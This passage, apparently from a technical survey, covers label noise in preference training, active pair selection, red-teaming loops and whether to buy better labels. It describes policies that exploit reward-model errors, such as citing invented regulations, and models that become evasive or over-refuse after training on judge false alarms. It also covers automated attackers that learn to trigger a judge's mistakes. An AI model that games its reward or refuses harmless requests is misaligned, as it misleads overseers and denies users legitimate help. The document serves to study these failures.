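| Less than 1 apart | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| Less than 1.5 apart | 3.8% | 2.6% |

The best setting moved 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs. Close pairs can evidently be useful, but the method is sensitive. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the same model scored 16.6% with this method, compared with 20.4% under DPO.

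Pang and colleagues also reran Selective DPO, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On Llama-3-8B, its raw win rate was again much higher than DPO's (30.4% against 16.8%), but its length-controlled win rate was slightly lower (8.9% against 9.4%). On an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, its raw win rate was only 1.1%, compared with 20.3% for DPO. Poorly chosen settings may explain a result that low, but the benefit of dropping hard pairs still seems to vary a lot between models and judges.

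### Which gap should guide selection

A pair can be close for the labeller or for the model being trained. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, studied data labelled by a reward model. Earlier work had found it useful to select pairs with a large gap in the labeller's scores, or pairs with a small gap in the scores of the model being trained, but the two rules often conflict.

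One way to combine the labeller's gap and the model's gap is to subtract the model's from the labeller's, counting the model's gap as negative when it prefers the other response. This is disagreement-based selection, and it favours the labeller's most confident errors. In one pair, the labeller preferred one response by 6.2 and the model preferred the other by 5.5, which gave a combined score of 11.7, nearly seven times the average. The rule would have put this pair near the top of the list, even though the labeller was wrong and the model was right.

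Huang and colleagues instead ignore which response the model ranks higher and subtract only the size of its gap. The same pair then scores 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. Pairs score high when the labeller is confident and the model's gap is small. When GPT-4 rechecked the selected pairs, it agreed with the labels noticeably more often than it did for pairs chosen by the disagreement rule.

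Two models trained on the top 40% of pairs by this measure beat models trained on a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Like RobustBoost, however, the measure cannot distinguish a wrong label from a confident model error. If the labeller had been right and the model confidently wrong, the pair would also have scored 0.7, and training would have skipped an error the model really made.

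Huang and colleagues also prove that always training on the pair with the largest error takes less than half as many steps as choosing pairs at random. They measure error against the true reward, so their result, like AdaBoost's original guarantee, describes the benefit of concentrating on mistakes when all the labels are correct.

### Active selection of pairs

In active preference learning, the developers choose which pairs to label in the first place. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared several rules for doing this. For each prompt they collected responses from 30 language models and estimated each response's score and the uncertainty of that estimate. A rule then picked two responses, and an AI judge decided which was better. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, in percentage points, for a language model fine-tuned with DPO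 (averaged over four benchmarks) and for a reward model (on the RewardBench 2 test):

| Pair chosen | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two responses that are both likely to be best | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| One likely to be best, one likely to be worst | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +12.0 | +33.9 |

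Pairs of two strong answers gave worse results than random pairs for both the reward model and the fine-tuned model. Uncertain pairs hurt the fine-tuned model but made no clear difference to the reward model. Pairs with a large expected gap did best. Fine-tuned models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of them beat those trained on 60,000 random pairs, while reward models needed about 40,000 to match training on the full original dataset. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that large gaps give a less noisy signal, but they did not measure how often the judge was wrong on each kind of pair.

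These results are surprising at first because theory gives a reason to prefer close pairs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes querying near ties because they are the most ambiguous, and proves a guarantee on the number of labels needed. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label's information about the score gap d is σ(d)σ(−d). This is 0.25 at a tie and 0.018 at a gap of 4, so a label on a tie gives roughly 14 times as much information about that pair's gap.

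Responses are often close in quality because they are alike, and comparing two nearly identical answers shows little about what overseers value. If two answers differ in only one feature, such as the number of worked examples, the information about how much that feature matters is proportional to d²σ(d)σ(−d), where d is the reward gap between the answers and σ is the logistic function. This is zero at a tie and highest at a gap of about 2.4, where the overseer picks the better answer 92% of the time. A tie between two very different answers can still be informative. If overseers are split between a complete answer that is hard to read and a clear one that omits an exception, their choices show how they trade completeness against clarity.

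Active selection has done less well elsewhere. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) tested a method that picks the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap in the model's own scores. The model kept writing new responses during training, and AI judges labelled them. The active method had no consistent advantage over random pairs and made each round of selection and training about 20 times slower. It did prevent some collapses in the general abilities of one model, Gemma-2B. The study covered only this active method and models with at most 7 billion parameters.

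Human labels may make the task harder still. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests active methods on simulated control tasks, mostly with perfectly consistent artificial labels. With labels from crowd workers, no active method beat the same method using randomly chosen queries. Disagreement between workers may be the reason, since the paper's method assumes a single annotator, but all the methods fitted the human labels poorly.

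Adversarial training of a reward model searches for responses that the model overrates, and developers add them to the training data as the rejected half of a pair. If the search finds a good response that only looks like an exploit, the wrong label has nearly the maximum effect on the model. For example, when the response labeled "rejected" scores 4 above its partner, the pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. The method therefore depends on judging very accurately whether the responses it finds are bad.

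### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Developers can also change the loss. Conservative DPO, which Deng and colleagues use, assumes that each label is wrong with probability ε and mixes the losses for the two possible labels:

(1 − ε) × loss for the given label + ε × loss for the opposite label

This changes a pair's pull from σ(−d) to σ(−d) − ε. With ε = 0.1, the pull reaches zero at a gap of 2.2, and beyond that the loss pushes the gap back down, which keeps the model from becoming overconfident. But when the model ranks a pair against its label by a gap of 4, the pull only falls from 0.98 to 0.88, so the loss barely reduces the influence of apparent mistakes. Gao and colleagues tried a version of this on UltraFeedback, assuming that 40% of labels were wrong, and found no real improvement over plain DPO.

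Preference training methods designed to tolerate label noise can perform worse than standard ones when the labels are clean. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares plain DPO with two robust versions on a task in which a language model writes reward functions for a health programme. Without added noise, plain DPO had a win rate of 55%, against 40% and 35% for the robust versions. At a moderate noise level the order reversed, with 45% for plain DPO and 55% and 64% for the robust versions. A developer therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the noise rate before choosing a method.

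Pan and colleagues drop labels that conflict with those on similar responses, using the estimated noise rate to decide how many to drop. With 20% of the labels flipped, their method reduced the reward model's squared error by 11% on UltraFeedback and 36% on PKU-SafeRLHF. They note that it may fail when errors follow a pattern that looks like a real preference. For example, if reviewers applied last year's tax rules to every question of one kind, the wrong labels would all agree with each other.

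Most tests avoid this problem by flipping labels at random. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for instance, tested its method by swapping each pair's label with the same probability, up to 30%. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead made the errors depend on features of the case in simulated control tasks, and existing methods had difficulty detecting them. Good results with random flips may therefore be weak evidence of how a method would perform with overseers who keep making the same mistake.

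### How a policy exploits the reward model's errors

Even random errors matter once developers train the language model (the policy) against the reward model, because selecting for high scores also selects for errors in the response's favour. Suppose a response's score is its quality plus the reward model's error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 responses from the policy then scores 2.5 on average, half from quality and half from error.

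Systematic errors are worse because the policy can learn to trigger them every time. If the tax reviewers tended to choose answers that cited a regulation without checking that it existed, the reward model may give a higher score to any answer with a citation. The policy then learns to cite regulations in all its answers, including invented ones. It may also move towards kinds of answers that no overseer has compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a reward model's scores outside its labelled data are extrapolations. The penalty for drifting from the reference version limits this movement, but the policy can still exploit any error it finds within that limit.

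Pan and colleagues found that label noise can affect the policy in this way. They trained language models against different reward models and measured how often their responses to harmful requests were safe. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe responses on one benchmark was 21.7% with an ordinary reward model and 26.8% with their noise-resistant one. Gains on two other benchmarks were about two to three percentage points.

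Oh and colleagues saw more extreme exploitation when a weak judge, the small model DeBERTa, supplied the preferences. Some policies won over 90% of that judge's comparisons against their starting versions, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10%. A developer who tracked only the win rate would have thought the policies had improved.

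## Red-teaming loops: when flagged failures are the judge's mistakes

Red-teaming searches for outputs that a judge will call failures. Some of the outputs it finds are good ones that the judge got wrong, and training on those pushes the model away from good behaviour. Suppose the tax company runs a red-teaming loop because it worries that its model might help people evade tax. In each round, a person or another model writes questions that might draw out such help, a judge flags the answers it thinks provide that help, and the company trains the model to refuse those questions or answer them more safely.

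*MTSA* (2025) describes a loop of this kind for longer conversations. Training alternates between the attacking model and the target model, and the attacker's reward rises with the probability that a safety classifier assigns to the target's reply being unsafe.

An answer enters the training data only if the judge flags it. Selection therefore depends on the label, as it does in AdaBoost, and the data includes the judge's false alarms along with the real failures.

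### Fewer real failures, lower precision

Let p be the share of outputs that are real failures, t the share of real failures that the judge flags, and f the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake. The precision, meaning the share of flagged outputs that are real failures, is then

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

For a judge that catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of good outputs, 100,000 outputs divide up as follows:

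| Real failure rate | Real failures flagged | Good outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |
| 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |

This is the same effect as in Kalai and Servedio's table of rare failures, but with separate rates for the judge's two kinds of mistake. The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, while the real failures disappear. As a loop succeeds in reducing real failures, the judge's mistakes therefore make up a growing share of the cases it feeds back, unless the judge improves too. With this judge, false alarms outnumber real failures once the failure rate drops below about 2.2%.

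To hold precision at 83% while the failure rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the judge would have to lower its false-alarm rate to 0.018%, about 111 times lower than before. *ARES* (2026) describes a loop that repairs the reward model as well as the language model. The loop raised the reward model's average safety score on a standard benchmark from 93.2% to 97.6%, which cuts the errors by a factor of less than three.

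A red team can slow the decline by searching better, because p is the failure rate among the outputs it finds, not in ordinary use. But published data show precision falling over successive rounds. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave writers a passage and asked them for a sentence that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. The writers tried to make a model choose the wrong one of these three labels. Other people then checked the cases where the model and the writer disagreed:

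| Round | Model disagreed with the writer | Checkers confirmed a model error | Confirmed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 49% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 49% |

From the first round to the second, confirmed errors fell by 56% and unconfirmed ones by 25%. That is roughly what the formula predicts if the model improves and the writers don't. But the rounds also differed in other ways, since writers got up to ten attempts instead of five after the first round, and the third round added new kinds of text. Some of the unconfirmed cases were probably ambiguous rather than wrong.

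### How often judges raise false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 2% is optimistic for current judges. Most measurements come from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had people rate 1,361 responses from four models from 0 to 1 for how far each jailbreak had succeeded. Five of the seven existing automatic judges they tested scored responses too high, by 0.15 to 0.48 on average. The worst looked for phrases that signal a refusal and counted every other response as a success. Many of those responses were vague or incoherent, partly because jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. The judge Souly and colleagues built also scores how specific and convincing a response is, and its average error was 0.01.

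More recent judges still make a fair number of mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judging methods that all used the same underlying model. The best had false-alarm rates of 5.8% and 3.9% on two datasets. If 1% of outputs are real failures, and a judge catches 90% of them with a 3.9% false-alarm rate, only 19% of the outputs it flags are real failures. The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that no judge was reliable on every test and that small changes in formatting or wording could alter the verdicts.

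A judge that does well on a test set can still be wrong about most of the responses it flags in a red-teaming loop if real failures are rare. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, people checked a judge's verdicts on 500 responses. The judge missed only 3 of 186 unsafe responses but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, so 81% of its flags were right. If only 1% of responses were unsafe and the judge's error rates stayed the same, only 7% of its flags would be right.

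In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused the request and then explained the danger or suggested a legitimate alternative. The judge apparently reacted to the topic. Training against these verdicts would teach the model to stop explaining its refusals.

### Searches that exploit the judge

The precision formula assumes a fixed false-alarm rate f, but a search for answers the judge will flag can raise it. Suppose the tax company's judge wrongly flags 60% of good answers that mention offshore accounts and 1.4% of other good answers. If offshore accounts appear in 1% of answers, the overall false-alarm rate is about 2%. An automated attacker rewarded for each flag will soon ask about offshore accounts far more often. Once half its questions are about them, the false-alarm rate is 31%. At a real failure rate of 1%, precision falls from 31% to 3%, although neither the judge nor the tax model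 has changed.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect even without learning. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 100 attempts at one request produce at least one false alarm 87% of the time. Some attacks make up to 10,000 attempts, and at that number a false-alarm rate of just 0.01% produces at least one false alarm 63% of the time. In reality, a judge's errors on similar outputs are correlated, so some requests would produce many false alarms and others none.

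*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested five attack methods on four open-weight models and had people label 6,642 of the outputs that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, 1,437 of these (22%) were harmful, though its text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs. The labellers' standard for harm was not especially strict, since they counted instructions as harmful even if they would not work.

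The judge was a version of the one by Souly and colleagues, which had shown almost no average bias in their tests. That result is compatible with a precision of 22%, because most attempts in these attacks don't produce a real failure. If about 0.6% of the outputs a judge sees are real failures, a 2% false-alarm rate also gives a precision of 22%.

Human labellers did not consistently rate the outputs as more harmful after further optimisation. On one small model, the attack that relied on many attempts had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after correcting for false alarms.

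Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced sample of the flagged outputs. They would probably do better on ordinary outputs, because this sample contained only outputs that one judge had already flagged, which left out most of the easy cases. But a red-teaming loop trains on the same kind of sample, so the judges' low accuracy on it still matters.

In reinforcement learning, one false alarm can strongly affect the attacker. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop for testing the filters around a language model at an Australian bank. The attacker writes 12 attacks for each goal, and training compares their rewards, much as GRPO does. If the judge wrongly counts one attack as a success and the other 11 fail, the attacker learns to write more attacks like that one.

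People at the bank checked early results by hand and found that rewards could overstate the number of real failures. The judge sometimes gave credit for a reply that violated a different policy from the one under test. Liu and colleagues now score broken or unreadable results as failed attacks and exclude them from training. They also compared other judges with the original on recorded conversations, but have not shown that changing the judge improves training.

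*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a larger system in which an attacker and a defender train against each other. The system includes filters for attacks that succeed only trivially. One filter rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the model to translate or rephrase it, since the attacker learns nothing new from the reply.

### When people are the judges

People also make more mistakes on the cases a search turns up. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, asked contractors whether short story continuations introduced an injury. Two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary continuations and 10.2% of those written to fool a classifier. As the classifier improved, the contractors tended to find more borderline cases.

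In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks from crowdworkers and had three reviewers rate the success of 1,000 of them. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. When they included the attacker's own rating, kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 after they reduced the ratings to yes or no. Without the attacker's rating, the yes-or-no figure was 0.55. Some attacks asked for technical instructions, and the crowdworkers may not have known enough to tell whether the answers were dangerous.

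*Paved with True Intents* (2026) also reports a kappa of 0.55 for borderline prompts drawn from a strong safety classifier's errors. Agreement was higher in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), where two evaluators disagreed about harm in only 32 of 720 English responses.

Clear definitions probably account for some of the difference. Ziegler and colleagues told labellers that an injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and tested them on ten examples. Ganguli and colleagues let the crowdworkers decide what "harmful" meant. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study, found that some red-teamers have people check their automatic verdicts, but that the field has no common standards for choosing those people or designing the checks.

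### What false alarms teach the model

If the tax company's judge flags an answer that explains the difference between legal tax avoidance and illegal evasion, the next round of training teaches the model to refuse that question. The training data excludes good answers to similar questions because the judge did not flag them, so the model may start refusing all such questions.

Correct labels can also lead a model to refuse harmless prompts if it learns to refuse certain words or topics instead of harmful requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) cites earlier work that traces many such refusals to this overgeneralisation. Studies of over-refusal usually count the refusals without tracing them to the labels that caused them, so it is unclear how many come from false alarms.

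If a loop measures only successful attacks, over-refusal will look like progress, since a model that refuses everything never produces a harmful answer. In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, the models hardest to attack generated 16 responses and kept those that a preference model rated least harmful. The researchers noticed that these models tended to be harmless by being evasive.

One remedy is to add harmless prompts that look like attacks, with helpful answers, to the training data. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this by generating four responses to each such prompt and training on one that is not a refusal. Its larger model refused 17.5% of the time, and for 9% of prompts all four responses were refusals. If refusals were spread evenly over the prompts, that would happen for only about 0.1% of them. The method had to drop these prompts, so it leaves out the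 harmless prompts that the model refuses most consistently.

Developers can also measure harm and needless refusals together, as *ReSI* (2026) does, and reject updates that make either one worse. *Enmo Safety* (2026) ran seven rounds of a loop that edits a model's instructions but not its weights. One accepted change reduced refusals of harmless requests from 33.3% to 26.7%, while the rate of unsafe behaviour stayed at 1.1%, a single case in a small test set of 90. The loop had at first rejected the same change because a technical error removed one row, which raised the measured unsafe rate from 1 in 90 to 1 in 89.

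Reducing needless refusals can also make models comply with more harmful requests. *EmoRSS* (2026) adjusts models that refuse harmless requests written in emotional language. Compliance with harmful requests did not change in one model but rose from 0.52% to 2.08% in another.

### Training on questions that fooled a model

Experiments on question answering and reading comprehension show more directly what happens when developers train on apparent failures. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, assigned crowdworkers at random to write questions about short Wikipedia passages. Some earned a bonus for each question that fooled a model, and others wrote questions without a model. The researchers then trained several models on equal numbers of questions. The table shows how often RoBERTa, a standard language model of the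 time, gave exactly the right answer. The first two columns come from workers who were trying to fool another model, BERT:

| Test set | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random questions from the same group | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier adversarial questions | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP (also adversarial) | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| BioASQ | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |
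| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial tests but usually worsened them elsewhere. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions instead of adversarial ones.

The comparison between the first two columns matters more for red-teaming. Both sets came from people trying to fool the model, but the first kept only the successes. It generally did worse, and wrong labels are one possible reason. Roughly 27% of the questions fooled BERT. If 5% of all questions had a wrong answer marked as correct, and BERT gave a different answer to each of them, those questions would make up about 18% of the successes. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check about a fifth of the questions, but did not report a separate error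 rate for those that fooled the model.

The questions that fooled BERT were also less varied. In test samples of 1,130 questions each, 50 of the questions that fooled BERT began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary ones. This narrower range could explain the poor results even if every label were right.

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports better results over 20 rounds. Workers wrote sentences about ten passages, and the model's task was to judge whether each sentence followed from its passage. One group tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round, while another group wrote without a model. Three other people checked each example, and the researchers kept it if all three agreed. Otherwise, two more people checked it, and the researchers kept it only if four of the five agreed.

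Models trained on ordinary data were more accurate for the first four rounds. By the end, the model trained on adversarial data made 26% fewer errors on a test written by experts. The adversarial data included the workers' failed attempts to fool the model as well as their successful ones, so the selection was milder than in the first column of the table above.

The checks removed 37% of the adversarial examples and 30% of the ordinary ones. The checks may well have been essential, but the study has no unchecked version for comparison. The adversarial data helped only on new sentences about the same ten passages and gave no advantage on two outside datasets.

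Automatically generated examples may need even more checking. For *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark of altered sentences, curation discarded roughly 86% to 96% of the candidates on three of the tasks. One requirement for keeping a candidate was that at least four of five annotators agreed on its label and that this label matched the original sentence's.

### The case for searching anyway

The best argument for red-teaming is that random sampling rarely finds rare failures. Ziegler and colleagues built a classifier to filter out story continuations that introduced an injury. Even before adversarial training, they estimated that only about 3 in 100,000 accepted continuations introduced an injury. A reviewer who read accepted continuations at random, at ten seconds each, would need about 93 hours to find one failure. Contractors with a tool that suggested wording changes found one every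 13 minutes.

The researchers attacked the classifier in three ways and trained it on the results. The time needed to find a new failure then rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The share of harmless continuations that the classifier wrongly rejected fell slightly, from 25.5% to 24.5%. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, which suggests that the training had not created many new weaknesses.

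One likely reason is that labellers reviewed the contractors' submissions before training. The contractors were supposed to submit only continuations they thought were injurious, but labellers confirmed 46% of those written by hand for the training set and 62% of those written with the tool. The rest stayed in the training data as harmless examples, so the classifier also learned which suspicious-looking text to accept.

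Rejecting a harmless continuation also mattered little in this task, because the system could generate another, and readers rated the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. A tax model that refuses a harmless question can't make up for it this way. Ziegler and colleagues also tried training a language model to find failures automatically by rewarding it when two classifiers disagreed. It often found harmless text that one of them had wrongly rejected.

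Rechecking flagged cases takes little work because there are so few of them. In the last row of the precision table, the judge flags 2,088 of 100,000 outputs, and only 90 of these are real failures. A second judge with the same error rates but independent mistakes would keep 81 real failures and about 40 false alarms, raising precision from 4% to 67%. A third such judge would raise it to 99%. The two extra checks would add about 2,200 verdicts to the 100,000 in the first pass, an increase of about 2%.

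The weak point of this plan is its assumption that the judges make independent mistakes. If the second judge repeated half of the first one's false alarms, precision would reach only 8%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that automatic judges share many mistakes. When all the other judges got an output wrong, the remaining judge was right as little as 17% of the time.

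## Better labels or more weight: supervising where overseers fail

An overseer who doubts a label can pay for a better one, an option AdaBoost doesn't have. Whether this is worth the money depends mostly on why the first label was wrong.

### When more opinions help

If three reviewers each give a wrong verdict with probability e, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³. The same formula gives the error bound for Schapire's vote of three classifiers. With three and five reviewers, the results are:

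| Error of one reviewer | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 25% | 16% | 10% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% |

Voting helps most where reviewers are fairly good. If each reviewer is wrong 40% of the time, it takes about 41 reviewers to bring the majority's error down to 10%. If each is wrong more than 50% of the time, every extra pair of reviewers makes the result worse.

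An average error rate can hide questions of the last kind. Suppose reviewers are wrong on 40% of difficult tax questions overall, but the rate is 10% for half of these questions and 70% for the other half. A majority vote of three reviewers lowers the 10% to 2.8% but raises the 70% to 78%. The average is then 41%, so the company has paid for three times as many reviews without reducing the overall error rate.

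When errors are independent, disagreement with the model is a good guide to where a second opinion is worth buying. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with a 10% error rate for both overseer and model, the two disagree on 180 cases, and the overseer is wrong on 90 of them. The company could triple the weight of those 180 cases, or get two more verdicts on each and take the majority:

| What the company does | Extra labels | Wrong labels left | Noise share |
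|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| Triples the weight of the 180 cases | 0 | 100 | 21% |
| Relabels the 180 cases | 360 | 28 | 2.8% |
| Relabels the 180 cases, then triples their weight | 360 | 28 | 4.7% |
| Relabels all 1,000 cases | 2,000 | 28 | 2.8% |

Relabelling everything is no better than relabelling only the cases where the model and the overseer disagree. In the 820 cases where they agree, the new votes correct about eight wrong labels and make about eight correct ones wrong. If the model were more accurate than the reviewers, the new votes would introduce more errors than they corrected.

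These figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. If they all learned last year's rules, they will make the same mistakes wherever the rules have changed, and extra verdicts won't correct them. The company then needs a reviewer who knows the new rules.

### Cheap labellers and an expert

Suppose the company can ask cheap generalist reviewers or a much more expensive tax lawyer. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) studies a learner in this position, which must match the lawyer's verdicts while asking for as few of them as possible. An obvious plan is to have the generalists and the lawyer label the same sample of questions, train a second classifier to predict where they will differ, and send the lawyer only the questions where it predicts a difference.

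The plan fails if the second classifier overlooks a kind of question that the generalists get wrong. The learner then keeps receiving wrong labels on those questions, and collecting more labels from the generalists does not help. Zhang and Chaudhuri put a strict limit on how many differences between the generalists and the lawyer the second classifier may miss. Within that limit, it sends as few questions as possible to the lawyer. The limit tightens as the learner aims for a lower error. The lawyer still labels some questions the generalists would have got right, but the bias in the labels shrinks towards zero.

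They also train the second classifier only on questions where the remaining candidate models disagree, because the learner queries only those. If those make up 5% of all questions, training the classifier takes about a twentieth as many labels from the lawyer.

How much the company saves depends on where the generalists make mistakes. If they err mainly near the decision boundary, where an active learner requests nearly all its later labels, the lawyer has to provide all of those labels. In the worst case, the method needs about as many expert labels as active learning with the expert alone. Generalists' errors on hard questions probably often cluster near the boundary.

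The approach suits errors that follow a pattern, because a classifier can learn to predict them. Zhang and Chaudhuri acknowledge that it does less well when the weak labeller's errors are random. Voting works better on random errors than on patterned ones. A company would therefore want to know which kind of error it has before choosing between more generalists and one lawyer. *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (Chen, 2022) treats the need for a good second classifier as a strong assumption and gives an algorithm that avoids it. The algorithm also doesn't require the weak labeller's accuracy to be known in advance.

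### Sending the difficult pairs to a better judge

Recent work applies the same idea to preference pairs. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a fast reward model on 6,766 pairs and passed the pairs it was least sure about to DeepSeek-R1, a slower reasoning model. On RewardBench, a standard test of about 3,000 pairs, the combined accuracy was:

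| Pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Routing 42.5% of the pairs by uncertainty achieved 86% of the possible improvement, compared with 36% when the pairs were chosen at random. On RM-Bench, a harder test, routing 44% of the pairs by uncertainty raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for random routing.

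The method separates two kinds of uncertainty. A pair of responses may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case a better judge can help. Or the two responses may be so close that people would disagree about which is better, and then another verdict adds little. The method routes pairs by the first kind only. Many schemes for finding hard cases mix the two, so they spend part of the expert's time on near ties.

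Routing by uncertainty also misses confident mistakes. On the safety questions in RewardBench, routing the 42.5% most uncertain pairs gave 90.0% accuracy, while routing the same number at random gave 91.6%. Training a language model with the combined system produced small gains. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard was 29.8% with uncertain pairs routed, 28.5% with random pairs routed and 28.1% with no routing.

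In *RLTHF*, Xu and colleagues sent difficult pairs to people instead. GPT-4o supplied the first labels, and the reward model trained on them pointed to the doubtful ones. The method then did the following in each round:

1. It flipped the labels that the reward model contradicted most strongly, without asking anyone.
2. It gave people the next most doubtful pairs.
3. It built a new training set from the human labels, each repeated several times, and the pairs where the reward model agreed most strongly with GPT-4o. It left out the doubtful pairs in between.
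4. It trained a new reward model on this set.

On HH-RLHF, agreement with human preferences rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the data. On TL;DR, a set of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7%.

A further experiment bears directly on the choice between better labels and more weight. Xu and colleagues ran five rounds with parts of the method switched off:

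| Version | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, but no repetition and no pairs left out | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

The corrected labels barely helped by themselves, because they were too few to outweigh the wrong labels that remained. They needed extra weight, and the doubtful labels around them had to be removed. Too much weight hurt, though, since eight copies of each human label worked less well than four. Concentrating on hard cases helped a great deal here, but it came after someone had checked the labels.

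The study counts the human label as correct by definition, so it can't show what happens when people mislabel the difficult pairs. They may have mislabeled some of them. Language models trained on the method's labels won 58.1% of comparisons against a baseline on HH-RLHF, while those trained entirely on human labels won 55.7%. Xu and colleagues suggest the difference arose because their method left out some noisy human labels.

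All these schemes need a first judge that can recognize when a case is too hard for it to judge reliably. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) requires this of AI judges and notes that language models do not reliably report their own uncertainty.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

With a fixed budget, paying for better labels means having fewer of them. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured this trade-off on yes-or-no language tasks. A correct label cost $1 in an imaginary currency, and a weak label, from a small language model, cost $0.10. They trained Llama-3 8B first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones, and found three regimes:

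- With up to $64, it was best to buy only weak labels. Sixty-four correct labels are too few to teach the model the task, and 640 weak ones teach it more.
- With $256 to $512, a mixture was best. The weak labels taught the model most of what they could, and the correct ones improved on that.
- From about $1,024, it was best to buy almost only correct labels.

They also tried spending the correct labels on the cases where the model was least certain after the first stage. Averaged over three datasets, the best results at each budget were:

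| Budget | Best share of weak labels, random choice | Accuracy, random choice | Accuracy, uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 79% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 87% |

Choosing uncertain cases helped only at $257, and the gain was within the margin of error. The test also favoured this approach, because the expensive labels were correct even on hard cases. For comparison, adding two worked examples to the prompt gained five points at $65.

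Label quality probably matters more relative to quantity as models improve. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Llama-3 70B needed fewer correct labels than the 8B model, and GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten. Such a model can already answer most of the questions, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. An overseer of a strong model might therefore do better with a few dozen labels checked by several experts than with thousands made quickly.

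### Training on easy cases instead

The opposite policy is to leave out the hard cases, train on easy ones that overseers label reliably, and hope that the model generalises. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this on school and college questions in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They compared accuracy on hard questions after training on easy data, after training on hard data, and with no training. If these accuracies were, for example, 58%, 60% and 50%, easy data would have recovered 80% of the benefit of hard data. In most of their experiments, easy data recovered between 70% and 100% of that benefit.

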